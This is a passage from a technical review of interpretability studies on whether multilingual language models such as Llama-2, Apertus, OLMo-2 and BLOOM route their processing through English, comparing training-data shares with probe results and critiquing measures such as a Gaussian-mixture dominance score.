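English is weaker in Apertus than in Llama-2 on both kinds of probe. On the Gaussian-mixture probe, Llama-2 pivots to a mixture of English and other languages, while Apertus pivots almost entirely to languages other than English. Aya-23's position is less clear, because the same probe shows a marked but temporary rise in its pivots to English.

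Other choices had smaller effects. For a given model and probe, the curves had similar shapes for questions about science, the humanities and the social sciences. Adding candidate languages lowered the confidence and raised the pivot rate, as one would expect when more languages share the same probability. Instruction tuning did not consistently shift the models toward English. The researchers had suspected it would because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data.

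### OLMo-2

The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo-2's training data, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) breaks the pretraining data down by source rather than by language. Web pages from a collection called DCLM-Baseline supply 3.71 of the 3.90 trillion tokens, or 95%. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training data, those pages went through filters similar to those used for RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* found a higher concentration of English in a sample of RefinedWeb than in Llama 2's data. OLMo-2's English share is therefore probably higher than Llama 2's 89.7%.

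The Gaussian-mixture probe's confidence remained high through almost all of OLMo-2's layers, and the probe rarely assigned a sentence to the wrong language with high confidence. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its confidence fell sharply near the start and recovered from the middle layers onward. This suggests that languages mix in some layers of those two models, whereas they apparently stay separate in OLMo-2. These results contradict the proportional hypothesis, under which English should be at least as strong in OLMo-2 as in Llama-2.

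OLMo-2 is an exception only on this probe. When the researchers decoded continuations with the logit lens, it showed a moderate rate of confident pivots. They suggest that the model separates languages early but is still biased toward English when it maps its representations to the vocabulary.

OLMo-2 may have seen too little text in other languages to merge them with English. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, observed something similar for individual languages in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Most languages came together in the model's middle layers, but those with little training data, such as Yoruba, joined last and remained partly separate. If this explanation is right, the curve rises and then falls, which none of the three hypotheses predicts. A language with almost no data would stay separate from English, one with somewhat more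 would rely on English, and one with plenty would no longer need to.

A rough calculation counts against this explanation, at least for Chinese. *Dolma* (2024) reports that 0.06% of the documents in Dolma, an earlier English-only collection, were still identified as Chinese after filtering. If the same fraction held for all of OLMo-2's tokens, the model would have seen about 2.3 billion Chinese tokens, nearly as many as Llama-2's 2.6 billion. But less than 3% of OLMo-2's data comes from Dolma, and OLMo-2's web pages may contain a smaller share of Chinese. If they don't, the number of tokens doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

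The architecture might be. Most current models rescale a hidden state before each layer processes it, but Walsh and colleagues rescale the layer's result instead:

usual design: h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

OLMo-2: h = x + Norm(Attention(x)).

Here x is the hidden state entering the layer, Attention is the step that draws on earlier tokens, and Norm is the rescaling. The change controls the size of the update that each layer adds, so it could affect how quickly the representations of different languages converge or diverge. Walsh and colleagues adopted it to make training more stable, and no one has tested its effect on latent language. Only one model in the comparison has this design, so the effects of its design cannot be separated from those of its data.

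### Test scores in place of shares

Bayazit and colleagues could not order the models by language share because developers have not fully released the training mixes, so they used accuracy on INCLUDE, averaged over 44 groups of languages. This average reflects how well a model handles many languages reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much of the training data was English.

Llama-3.1-8B scores 48.9% on INCLUDE and Aya-23-8B scores 40.1%, although Aya-23's developers built it for 23 languages and Llama-3.1 officially covers eight. A model can score well because its developers trained it for longer or on better data. Instruction tuning, which doesn't change the pretraining data, also raises the score, from 43.3% to 47.8% for EuroLLM-9B and from 48.9% to 52.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

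The scores hardly distinguish the models at the bottom of the ranking. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The two GPT-2 models score 25.9% and 26.2%, and Llama-2 scores 27.7%.

The models rank differently when multilingual ability is measured another way. The researchers also calculated how well each model predicts sentences in 21 languages, where a lower score is better. Llama-2 scores slightly better than Aya-23, at 170.0 to 172.0. Instruction tuning may explain part of this difference, since Aya-23 is instruction-tuned and tuning worsened the score in all three models tested with and without it.

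For Apertus, the published token counts allow an estimate of the English share. *Apertus* lists 4,815 billion tokens of English web text, 3,557 billion of text in other languages and 269 billion of code, mathematics and test material for the first stage of training:

4,815 ÷ (4,815 + 3,557 + 269) ≈ 56%.

This assumes that the developers drew on the sources in proportion to their size. The same calculation gives 54 to 56% English for the later stages, so the average over all 15 trillion tokens is also about 56%, with 39% in other languages. Some of the mathematics is in English too, which would raise the English share slightly.

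The table covers the five models whose results Bayazit and colleagues describe individually.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | English share | English in the intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | about 56% | weak on both kinds of probe |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | not established | strong on the logit lens, weaker on the Gaussian-mixture probe |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | not established | moderate on the logit lens, temporary on the Gaussian-mixture probe |
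| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | probably above 90% | moderate on the logit lens, slight on the Gaussian-mixture probe |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | 89.7% | strong on the logit lens, mixed with other languages on the Gaussian-mixture probe |

English presumably also makes up a very high share of GPT-2's pretraining data. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) found only a small percentage of other languages in OpenWebText, an open imitation of that data. But GPT-2 scores no better than chance in other languages, so it is poorly suited to studying whether languages share a space.

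The usable logit-lens evidence is mainly a comparison between Llama-2, whose pretraining data is about 90% English, and Apertus, whose data is about 56% English. English is less dominant in Apertus's intermediate layers, as both the proportional and the threshold hypotheses predict.

Unlike the bilingual models, Apertus was trained on non-English data spread over more than 1,800 languages, so its training data contains far more English than any other single language. Russian makes up 13.26% of the documents in the main multilingual source and Hindi 0.45%. If those percentages also hold for tokens, Apertus's training data was about 5% Russian and 0.17% Hindi, with about 11 times as much English as Russian and 320 times as much as Hindi.

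The invented formula that fitted the bilingual models, g = ln(English share ÷ own-language share) − 2.5, would give English a score of 0.47 against Russian and 0.96 against Hindi. English was weak in Apertus overall in the translation test, which included both languages. If it was weak for Hindi as well as for Russian, the ratio of the two shares cannot be what determines how dominant English is.

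The number of tokens may explain the result better. On the same assumption, Apertus was trained on about 26 billion tokens of Hindi, ten times as many as Llama-2's Chinese tokens, although the two languages' shares are similar. But English's share is also much lower in Apertus, and Apertus's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is about four times as large as Llama-2's. According to *Apertus*, the developers chose this vocabulary partly because it splits text more evenly across languages. Any of these differences could make English less dominant in the intermediate layers.

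### Changes during training

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints of one model, unlike comparing different models, keeps the architecture and vocabulary fixed. Bayazit and colleagues took ten checkpoints each from OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, matched by number of training tokens, from about 210 billion to about 4 trillion. They tested each checkpoint on sentences in 21 languages and counted a pivot only when the probe gave the wrong language a probability of at least 0.6.

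In OLMo-2, the Gaussian-mixture probe was confident from the first checkpoint onward. The logit lens's confidence settled during the first 20 to 30% of the period the checkpoints covered. Its rate of confident pivots was moderate and rose slowly.

In Apertus, the confidence of both probes rose sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through the period, and reached about 0.9 in the last quarter of the layers. This looks like the step that the threshold hypothesis predicts, so it matters whether the data mix changed at the same time.

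The period covers only the first 4 trillion of Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, so the change happened somewhere between 0.8 and 1.7 trillion. According to *Apertus*, the 8-billion-parameter model was still on its first data mix then and stayed on it until 7.038 trillion tokens. The other scheduled changes don't coincide with it either. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, reached its full value after 17 billion tokens. Two other settings of the training algorithm increased gradually until step 100,000, or about 420 billion tokens. The developers didn't double the amount of text per step until 8 trillion tokens.

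Since the language shares were constant, a threshold in share cannot explain the jump. There could be a threshold in the amount of training, with the model reorganizing its layers after enough training. But the checkpoints are about 420 billion tokens apart, so a change that took several hundred billion tokens could also look sudden.

The jump also doesn't show that English became more dominant, because confidence can rise for any language, including the correct one. Most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers, where a model prepares its output, whereas the claim about a latent language concerns earlier layers. Apertus may have become better at selecting its output language.

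OLMo-2 supports the narrower conclusion that the amount of training affects what a probe finds even when a language's share of the data is fixed. *OLMo-Detect* notes that the developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on a single pass through one mix, so its shares did not change either. Yet its rate of confident pivots on the logit lens rose slowly as training continued. Two models with the same share may therefore differ because one has seen more text.

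Later checkpoints of Apertus would provide only a weak test of how a language's share of the data relates to its dominance. After 7 trillion tokens, the share of training data in languages other than English fell from 41% to 38% and eventually to 33%, but mathematics and code made up most of the difference, and English web text stayed near 56%.

### Larger models and other families

A model's size may also affect its latent language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested four models several times the size of those above. They gave each model open-ended prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin and had it generate 720 sentences. They counted each word the model wrote as routed through English if the logit lens showed its English equivalent in the intermediate layers.

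Some Dutch and French words are spelled the same as in English, such as "water" in Dutch, so they can't be assigned to either language. Mandarin doesn't have this problem. For each model, the table shows the Mandarin results, the number of languages that Schut and colleagues list, and the average number of tokens the model's vocabulary needs for a Mandarin word from their word list.

| Model | Languages listed | Words routed through English | Tokens per Mandarin word |
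|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |

English becomes less common as the list of languages grows. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the order, because Gemma and Aya-23 use almost the same number of tokens per Mandarin word but are at opposite ends of the table. This is the best evidence from these four models that training data has an effect.

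The number of languages doesn't measure each language's share of the data, though, and the languages within a model don't follow the expected order. In Llama-3.1, Dutch has a lower rate (51%) than French (57%) or German (58%). If more training data reduced the reliance on English, Dutch would have the highest rate, because Llama-3.1's list includes French and German but not Dutch.

Schut and colleagues note that multilingual data also doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama-3.1, which averaged 68% and 55%, since French and German are listed as training languages for both. The researchers suggest that smaller models route more words through English because they have less room for separate representations. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and routes fewer words through English. Mixtral has more parameters than Llama-3.1 in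 total but uses only some of them for each token, so whether it counts as smaller depends on the method of counting.

Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. A test made up of nouns, like most of the word lists in this research, will therefore show more English than a test on ordinary text would.

They also ran an experiment that did not depend on decoding words. During generation, they added a vector representing a topic, such as animals, to the models' hidden states and checked whether the topic's word appeared in the output. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language, so the English bias in these models is probably more than an artifact of the logit lens.

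Lim and colleagues addressed size more directly by comparing models within a family: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used multiple-choice questions from three tests, the largest of which covers 122 languages. At every fourth layer they applied the logit lens and calculated

r = ln(p(answers in the prompt's language) ÷ p(the same answers in English)).

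A positive r means that the prompt's language is ahead, and a negative r means that English is. In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, r fell below zero in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, r was positive from layer 22 onward. The prompt's language was thus stronger relative to English in larger models.

If the models in each family learned from similar mixes of languages, then model size affects dominance even when a language's share stays the same. But the experiment's design may exaggerate the effect. Each prompt listed the possible answers in its own language without their English translations, so a model could raise the probability of the listed answers by copying them, and a larger model may copy better.

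The two studies also seem to disagree about Gemma-2-27B. Schut and colleagues found that it relied on English more than any other model they tested, yet Lim and colleagues found the prompt's language ahead in its later layers. The measures differ enough to explain this. Schut and colleagues count an English word that appears during the computation, which can happen even if the prompt's language has more probability on average in most layers.

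Size also made little difference in the earlier work on Llama-2, where Wendler and colleagues found that models of all three sizes passed through English in their intermediate layers. Perhaps a larger model can keep a language separate from English only if it has seen enough of that language, and Llama-2 had seen very little Chinese.

Another result from Lim and colleagues fits the idea of a hump. On a commonsense test in ten languages, they found a correlation of −0.9 between r and accuracy for each of the three Qwen models. Each model tended to answer worst in the languages where it leaned most toward answers in that language. If accuracy reflects the amount of training data, the models relied less on English for languages with less data, which is the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts.

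### A link that may come from the vocabulary

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, report the most direct link between the makeup of a model's training data and its internal geometry. They compared six models. Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B form an English-centered group, whose training data they describe as more than 80% English and less than 5% Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OpenR1-7B form a group with about 20% Chinese data, and GPT-OSS-20B serves as a balanced comparison. The paper cites no source for these shares.

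At each layer, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize whether a hidden state came from English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese text, using 5,000 sentences per language. The classifier learns one direction in the space of hidden states for each language. They then assigned every token in the model's vocabulary to the closest direction. At the layer where the most tokens were assigned to the Chinese direction, they calculated what percentage of those tokens were actually Chinese. The average was 16.43% in the group of models with more Chinese data and 3.90% in the English-centered group, a ratio of 4.2. They conclude that the training mix affects the model's internal structure.

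The main comparison among the six models is between one Llama family and one Qwen family, so the models are not six independent cases. OpenMath2 is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1, and the other two models in the Chinese group come from the Qwen2.5 family.

The figures themselves also suggest a simpler explanation. If the tokens were assigned to directions at random, the percentage of Chinese tokens would equal the percentage of Chinese in the whole vocabulary, however many tokens the Chinese direction received. The results look much like this:

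| Model | Vocabulary assigned to the Chinese direction | Percentage of those tokens that are Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4% | 15.7% |
| OpenR1-7B | 67.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 53.9% | 3.7% |

In the three Qwen models, the portion of the vocabulary assigned to Chinese nearly triples, while the percentage that is actually Chinese hardly changes. That percentage is also stable in the two Llama models, but lower. The fourfold difference may therefore mean only that Qwen's vocabulary contains about four times the proportion of Chinese tokens. Since vocabularies tend to follow the training mix, this measure would correlate with the mix even if the hidden states were unaffected. Dividing each result by the percentage of Chinese tokens in the model's whole vocabulary would show whether any effect remains.

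## Comparisons of languages within one model

Comparing languages within a single model avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models. The architecture, vocabulary, number of parameters and training run are the same for every language, but the languages' shares of the pretraining data can differ widely. BLOOM, for example, was trained on about 24 times as much English as Indonesian. If a language's share determines its dominance, the languages with the most text should be the most dominant in the intermediate layers.

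Comparing languages within one model does not isolate the effect of data share, because languages also differ in their script, in how many close relatives they have in the training data, and in how many tokens each word takes. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a language's share from that of its absolute amount of data, because within one model a language with twice the share has exactly twice the training tokens.

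### Moving texts to a common center

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that respond mainly to one or two languages. In the largest Llama-2 model they found about 23,000, of which only 836 were specific to English. Each of the other six languages they tested had between 4,980 and 6,154. They suspected that English had so few specific neurons because it was the model's dominant language, and they devised a score to test this.

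They ran translated versions of the same questions through the model and computed one vector per text at each layer. Averaging the vectors for a language k gives its center, v_k. To measure the dominance of a target language c, they moved each text h from its own language's center to the target's:

ĥ = h − v_k + v_c.

The score is the average similarity between the moved texts and the texts in the target language. A high score means other languages line up well with the target once the constant offset between them is removed.

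In Llama-2, the score was clearly higher with English as the target than with any other language. In the largest BLOOM model, several languages scored high, including English and Chinese, the two largest human languages in its training data. Both results fit the usual explanation, but they provide little evidence about how the score changes with a language's share of the data, because Tang and colleagues report the scores only as plotted lines, and in Llama-2 the six languages other than English each make up far less than 1% of the data.

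The score's formula also has a weakness, because any difference between "French moved to English" and "English moved to French" comes from the languages' centers alone. Each text can be written as its language's center plus a deviation, h = v_k + d_k. Moving it to language c replaces v_k with v_c, so the score compares v_c + d_k with v_c + d_c. Swapping the two languages changes the center but leaves both deviations the same.

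Suppose similarity is measured by cosine, and the deviations have length 1, have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and are perpendicular to a center of length L. The score is then (L² + 0.5)/(L² + 1), which is 0.75 for L = 1 and 0.95 for L = 3. English could therefore score highest either because its center is farther from zero or because its deviations match those of the other languages best. The researchers wanted to measure the match between deviations, but the score combines both effects.

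*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found a similar contrast between the two models with factual questions. When the input was Chinese, English dominated Llama-2's middle-to-upper layers, whereas BLOOM's contained a mixture of mostly European languages, such as English, French, Spanish and German. The mixture changed little with the input language. Pretraining share alone does not easily explain this, since Chinese is BLOOM's second-largest language and German is not among the languages its developers chose to include. German may appear because several European languages spell some words and fragments alike.

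### A dominance score for nine languages

Shani and Basirat designed their Gaussian-mixture probe to test whether one language dominates the others inside a model. They applied it to mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and covers 61 languages, and to a version of BLOOM that has 1.7 billion parameters and covers 46. Both models have 24 layers. They chose seven languages that both models had learned (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish) and two that neither had (Czech and Icelandic).

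The 100 test sentences came from news reports and Wikipedia. Where the vocabulary splits a word into several tokens, the researchers averaged the tokens' hidden states, so that each word counted once. Writing N_T(h) for the density of language T's Gaussian distribution at the point h, the probability that h belongs to T is

P(T | h) = N_T(h) ÷ sum of N_L(h) over all nine languages L.

For a text of n words in a source language S, the dominance of T over S is

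P(T | S) = (1/n) Σ P(T | h_j).

T's overall dominance is

D(T) = (1/8) Σ P(T | S), over all S other than T.

In both models the scores were close to zero in the first and last layers. They rose in layers 3 to 14 of mGPT and layers 5 to 18 of BLOOM, where most languages scored about 0.1. Hindi scored higher, at 0.14 to 0.20 in mGPT and 0.11 to 0.14 in BLOOM. Czech and Icelandic mostly scored lower, at 0.05 to 0.09 in the two models.

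Shani and Basirat conclude that no single language dominates. They interpret a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the words from the others, and they argue that the middle layers form a shared space without a mediating language. They found that the words the probe assigned most firmly to a foreign language were mostly punctuation marks and proper names, and that the nouns that crossed between English and French were largely cognates and loanwords, such as "decade" and "club". Such words probably overlap because they look alike in both languages, which could happen without one language mediating the other.

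The test could not have detected dominance by Russian in mGPT, although Russian and English are especially prominent in the model's training data. The probe can assign a hidden state only to one of the nine languages on its list, and Russian was not among them.

### Shares and scores in BLOOM

BLOOM's developers published the amount of text in each language, so the relationship can be checked directly. The table ranks the seven trained languages by their percentage of the corpus, measured in bytes, and by their dominance score. The seven scores are identical in every layer from 7 to 17 when rounded to two decimals.

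| Language | Share of corpus | Rank by share | Dominance score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 1 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| French | 12.9% | 2 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 10.8% | 3 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 4 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Arabic | 4.6% | 5 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Hindi | 1.5% | 6 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Indonesian | 1.2% | 7 | 0.09 | 7 |

Languages with equal scores share the average of their ranks. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Both columns average 4. Multiplying each language's two deviations from 4 and adding up the products gives 1.5, and the squared deviations add up to 28 for the shares and 27 for the scores. So

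ρ = 1.5 ÷ √(28 × 27) ≈ 0.05.

A perfect match between the two rankings would give 1 and a perfectly reversed order −1, so data share and score have practically no relationship in this sample. English has by far the largest share but ties for the second-lowest score, and Hindi has the highest score with about a twentieth as much text as English.

With only seven languages, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from −0.7 to 0.8, so these figures are compatible with either a strong positive or a strong negative relationship.

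The result is also sensitive to small choices. Rounding created the two ties, and the exact scores could put the correlation anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14. Removing Hindi raises it to 0.35, and removing Arabic as well, which leaves only languages in Latin script, returns it to 0.05. A Hindi character normally takes three bytes and most Indonesian characters take one, so measuring text in characters instead of bytes would give Hindi less text than Indonesian and change the correlation to −0.16.

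### Why 0.1 is not a low score

The probe gives all nine languages the same prior weight, which is sensible for this question. If the weights followed the training shares, a hidden state with no information about its language would get a probability of about 46% of being English, because English makes up about 46% of BLOOM's text in these nine languages. The scores would then rank the trained languages exactly by share, even if none of them dominated.

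Because the languages are weighted equally, the probe gives each of the nine a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11, if the hidden states contain no information about their language. Most trained languages score very close to this. A score of 0.10 for English can therefore mean that the probe could hardly tell the languages apart, rather than that English has little influence.

The dominance scores show that the probe had little ability to tell the languages apart. For each source language, the nine probabilities add up to 1, so the other eight languages receive whatever the text's own language does not. In layer 10 of BLOOM, the nine dominance scores add up to 0.90. The foreign languages together therefore receive an average of 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 of the probability, and the text's own language receives 0.20. A probe with no information would give it 0.11. The same calculation for layer 10 of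 mGPT gives 0.16. Describing the languages as dominating "only" 10% of each other's words leaves out that the eight foreign languages together receive most of the probability.

Shani and Basirat also report which language was the most probable for each word, and those results look much less balanced than the average probabilities, which differ by only a few hundredths. Averaged over the eight other languages, the Hindi distribution was the best match for 25% of words in BLOOM's middle layers, the French for 15% and the English for only 2%. The rate for Hindi is much higher than the rest, although the researchers describe it as slightly higher. When nine probabilities are nearly equal, a language with a small but consistent advantage can come first for a large fraction of the words.

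This result does not show that BLOOM uses Hindi as its internal language. Shani and Basirat suggest that Hindi's script, its distinctive punctuation or the way the vocabulary splits its words might be responsible. Such features can affect a Gaussian probe because its output depends on how widely each language's hidden states are spread as well as where they are centered. For example, two languages might have distributions with the same center in one dimension, but standard deviations of 1 and 2. For a hidden state at the center, the probe gives the narrower language 67% of the probability. At a distance of 3, it gives the narrower language 6% and the wider one 94%, even though the hidden state is equally far from the center of both.

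Tokenization may also explain why Czech and Icelandic score low. Shani and Basirat take these scores as a sign that languages the models were not trained on are less likely to impose their structure on others, which would be consistent with an effect of share. But in BLOOM, the probe's best match for 37% of Czech words was Icelandic. BLOOM was trained on neither language, so Icelandic is unlikely to be mediating Czech. More likely, the tokenizer splits words in both languages into many small pieces, which makes their averaged hidden states similar.

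### When a few directions hold most of the variance

A more serious problem is that the probe reduces the number of dimensions before fitting its distributions. Hidden states are usually anisotropic, meaning that they cluster in a narrow cone and vary mostly along a few axes. A method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance can therefore discard the differences between languages.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined this problem in 21 models from five families, using text in ten languages. They compared four measures of how much a model's languages share their representations:

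- λ, taken from Shani and Basirat's work, is the fraction of tokens that the Gaussian-mixture probe assigns to a foreign language.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbors among the hidden states and measures how many other languages they come from. It uses all the dimensions.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
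- Average neuron correlation (ANC) measures whether individual neurons respond in the same way to translations of the same sentences.

As an outside check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it on the same tasks in other languages. A model whose languages share representations should transfer more of what it learned. The table gives results for six models. "Dimensions kept" is the number of dimensions needed, at the layer where sharing peaks, to retain 98% of the variance, the cutoff Shani and Basirat also used.

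| Model | λ | ILO | Dimensions kept | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 20 of 1,024 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 of 4,096 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 2 of 2,048 | 0.65 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 of 2,048 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 of 4,096 | 0.41 |

The λ measure fails in two ways. The first occurs in the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model with more than a billion parameters, where λ is high because the probe keeps only two dimensions of the hidden state and discards the information about language. Holmström and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers to identify a hidden state's language. In the middle layers of these models, a classifier using only the two dimensions did no better than chance, while one using only the discarded dimensions was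 almost always right.

The opposite failure occurs with XGLM, a multilingual model whose languages share a good deal according to ILO and which transfers well from English to other languages. Its variance is spread over many dimensions, the probe separates its languages easily, and λ stays near zero, as it does for OPT, a model trained almost entirely on English.

Among the other measures, CKA hardly varied between models and had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with transfer. ANC's correlation was 0.84, but it came mostly from differences between model families. ILO's was 0.90, and it was the only one that also held within families. ILO can't replace the dominance score, though, because it measures how thoroughly languages mix, not which language the others cluster around.

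### Does the result survive?

Holmström and colleagues tested λ but not the dominance score D. They point out that the two measure different things and need not change together. But both are calculated from the same probabilities in the same reduced space. If that space contains no information about language, every language's D will be near 1/9, whether or not English dominates in the discarded dimensions.

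This is directly relevant to Shani and Basirat's result for BLOOM, because Holmström and colleagues included the same 1.7-billion-parameter version. λ peaked at layer 11, where the procedure kept two of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Two is the minimum the procedure allows, so it would have kept two even with a cutoff of 90%.

Shani and Basirat's scores also change abruptly, as one would expect from this explanation. In BLOOM, all nine languages score 0.00 in layer 4 and between 0.09 and 0.14 in layer 5. They stay near those values until layer 18, then fall to 0.01 or less in layer 19. If the number of dimensions kept dropped suddenly and later recovered suddenly, it would produce this pattern even if the dominant language stayed the same.

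The probe's accuracy doesn't fit perfectly. It assigned an average of 55% of words in BLOOM's middle layers to the correct language, when guessing would give 11%, so the reduced space in Shani and Basirat's experiment must have contained some information about language. They used different sentences and languages, averaged the tokens of each word, and fitted distributions that can separate groups along curved boundaries, which the simple classifiers can't do. Still, a text's own language received an average probability of only about 0.20, too little for the balanced scores to rule out a dominant language.

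The word lists suggest that the two dimensions might partly represent a word's position in its sentence. In mGPT, all 20 of the Indonesian words listed as leaning strongly toward English, with a likelihood ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, begin with a capital letter. Many of the French ones do too, including "Pour" and "Malgré". These words probably came first in their sentences, and each sentence was a separate input to the model. In many language models the first token of an input has an unusually large hidden state, so a few hundred first words could account for most of the variance in a layer. The probe would then partly be comparing word positions. Repeating the analysis without the first word of each sentence would test this.

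The claim that no language dominates BLOOM is therefore unproven, but that doesn't make it more likely that one does. The evidence from mGPT is also uncertain. Holmström and colleagues did not test that model, but its scores jump in the same way between layers 2 and 3, from at most 0.03 to at least 0.09, so it may have the same problem. Shani and Basirat's more general finding that languages overlap in the middle layers has better support, because ILO, which does not depend on the reduced space, also rises toward the middle of the larger BLOOM models.

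Keeping more dimensions would not by itself fix the score. With all dimensions, the classifiers identified the language correctly at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model. A Gaussian-mixture probe that used this information would probably assign most text to its own language and give every other language a score near zero, even in a model whose hidden states decode to English words. This is one reason geometric and decoding probes can disagree, as Bayazit and colleagues found. The score varies between roughly 1/9 and 0 depending on how much information about language the reduction keeps, and neither extreme shows which language the others rely on.

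The same problem could explain why the Gaussian-mixture probe separated languages more confidently in OLMo-2 than in Llama-2 or Aya-23. If the reduction left many dimensions in OLMo-2 and only a few in the other two, the contrast would reflect how variance is distributed more than anything about English. OLMo-2's unusual placement of the rescaling step might affect that distribution. Holmström and colleagues tested none of these three models, so this explanation is a conjecture, but counting the dimensions left at each layer would be an easy way to check it.

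Checkpoints of BLOOM show that λ can change greatly without any change in the corpus. In the 1.1-billion-parameter version, λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, and ILO jumped at the same time. The 560-million-parameter version had no such jump during pretraining. After instruction tuning, its λ rose from 0.21 to 0.84, its ILO rose from 0.25 to 0.37, and the number of retained dimensions fell from 20 to 2. The accompanying rise in ILO suggests that the models began to share more across languages, although the drop in dimensions exaggerates the rise in λ.

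The original 560-million-parameter BLOOM would be a better model for repeating the comparison of shares and scores. It was trained on the same corpus, and its reduced space retains enough information about language for the classifier restricted to that space to be at least 77% accurate at every layer. Adding Chinese and more of BLOOM's other languages would extend the ranking beyond seven languages, and comparing languages within one script would limit the influence of spelling and punctuation. The languages would still differ in their grammar, their related languages and the quality of their text, and no choice of probe can control for those differences.

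## Training runs that vary the share of English

Unlike the comparisons so far, experiments by a few groups on small models change a language's share of the data while keeping the rest of the training the same. The fullest set of runs is in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Abir Harrasse, Florent Draye and colleagues. Besides the run without English described earlier, they trained the same small model on four data mixes that were 90, 70, 50 and 20% English.

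### Five languages in four mixes

German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest of each mix equally. The main models use the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. A second set of models, with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters, was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, in all five languages.

Harrasse and colleagues gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, or 3.55 billion tokens for the larger design. If the shares refer to tokens, the larger models received these amounts:

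| English share | Share of each other language | English tokens | Tokens of each other language | English ÷ each other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 3.20 billion | 0.09 billion | 36 |
| 70% | 7.5% | 2.49 billion | 0.27 billion | 9.3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.78 billion | 0.44 billion | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.71 billion | 0.71 billion | 1 |

All the models use one tokenizer with 119,547 tokens, which the researchers trained on equal amounts of the five languages. Differences between the models therefore can't come from a change in vocabulary, as they could in the comparison of Llama-2 with Swallow and LLM-jp. The tokenizer still splits Arabic more than English, using an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. The researchers classify 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, compared with 58% of the English ones. But this disparity is the same in every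 mix, so it can't by itself explain a change between mixes.

Because the total number of tokens is fixed, the design can't separate the effect of a language's share from the effect of the amount of text in that language. It also includes only one model of each size per mix, so a small effect of the mix can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs.

### The multilingual score

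Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward step, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate these steps using parts that are easier to interpret. At layer ℓ it takes the vector h_ℓ entering the MLP and computes

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ),

where W_ℓ and b_ℓ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z_ℓ is the activity of one feature. There are 24,576 features per layer, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token, so a feature tends to become active for something recognizable, such as a particular word, a topic or a language. The transcoder then reconstructs the output of each MLP from the active features of that layer and all earlier ones, which is why it is called "cross-layer".

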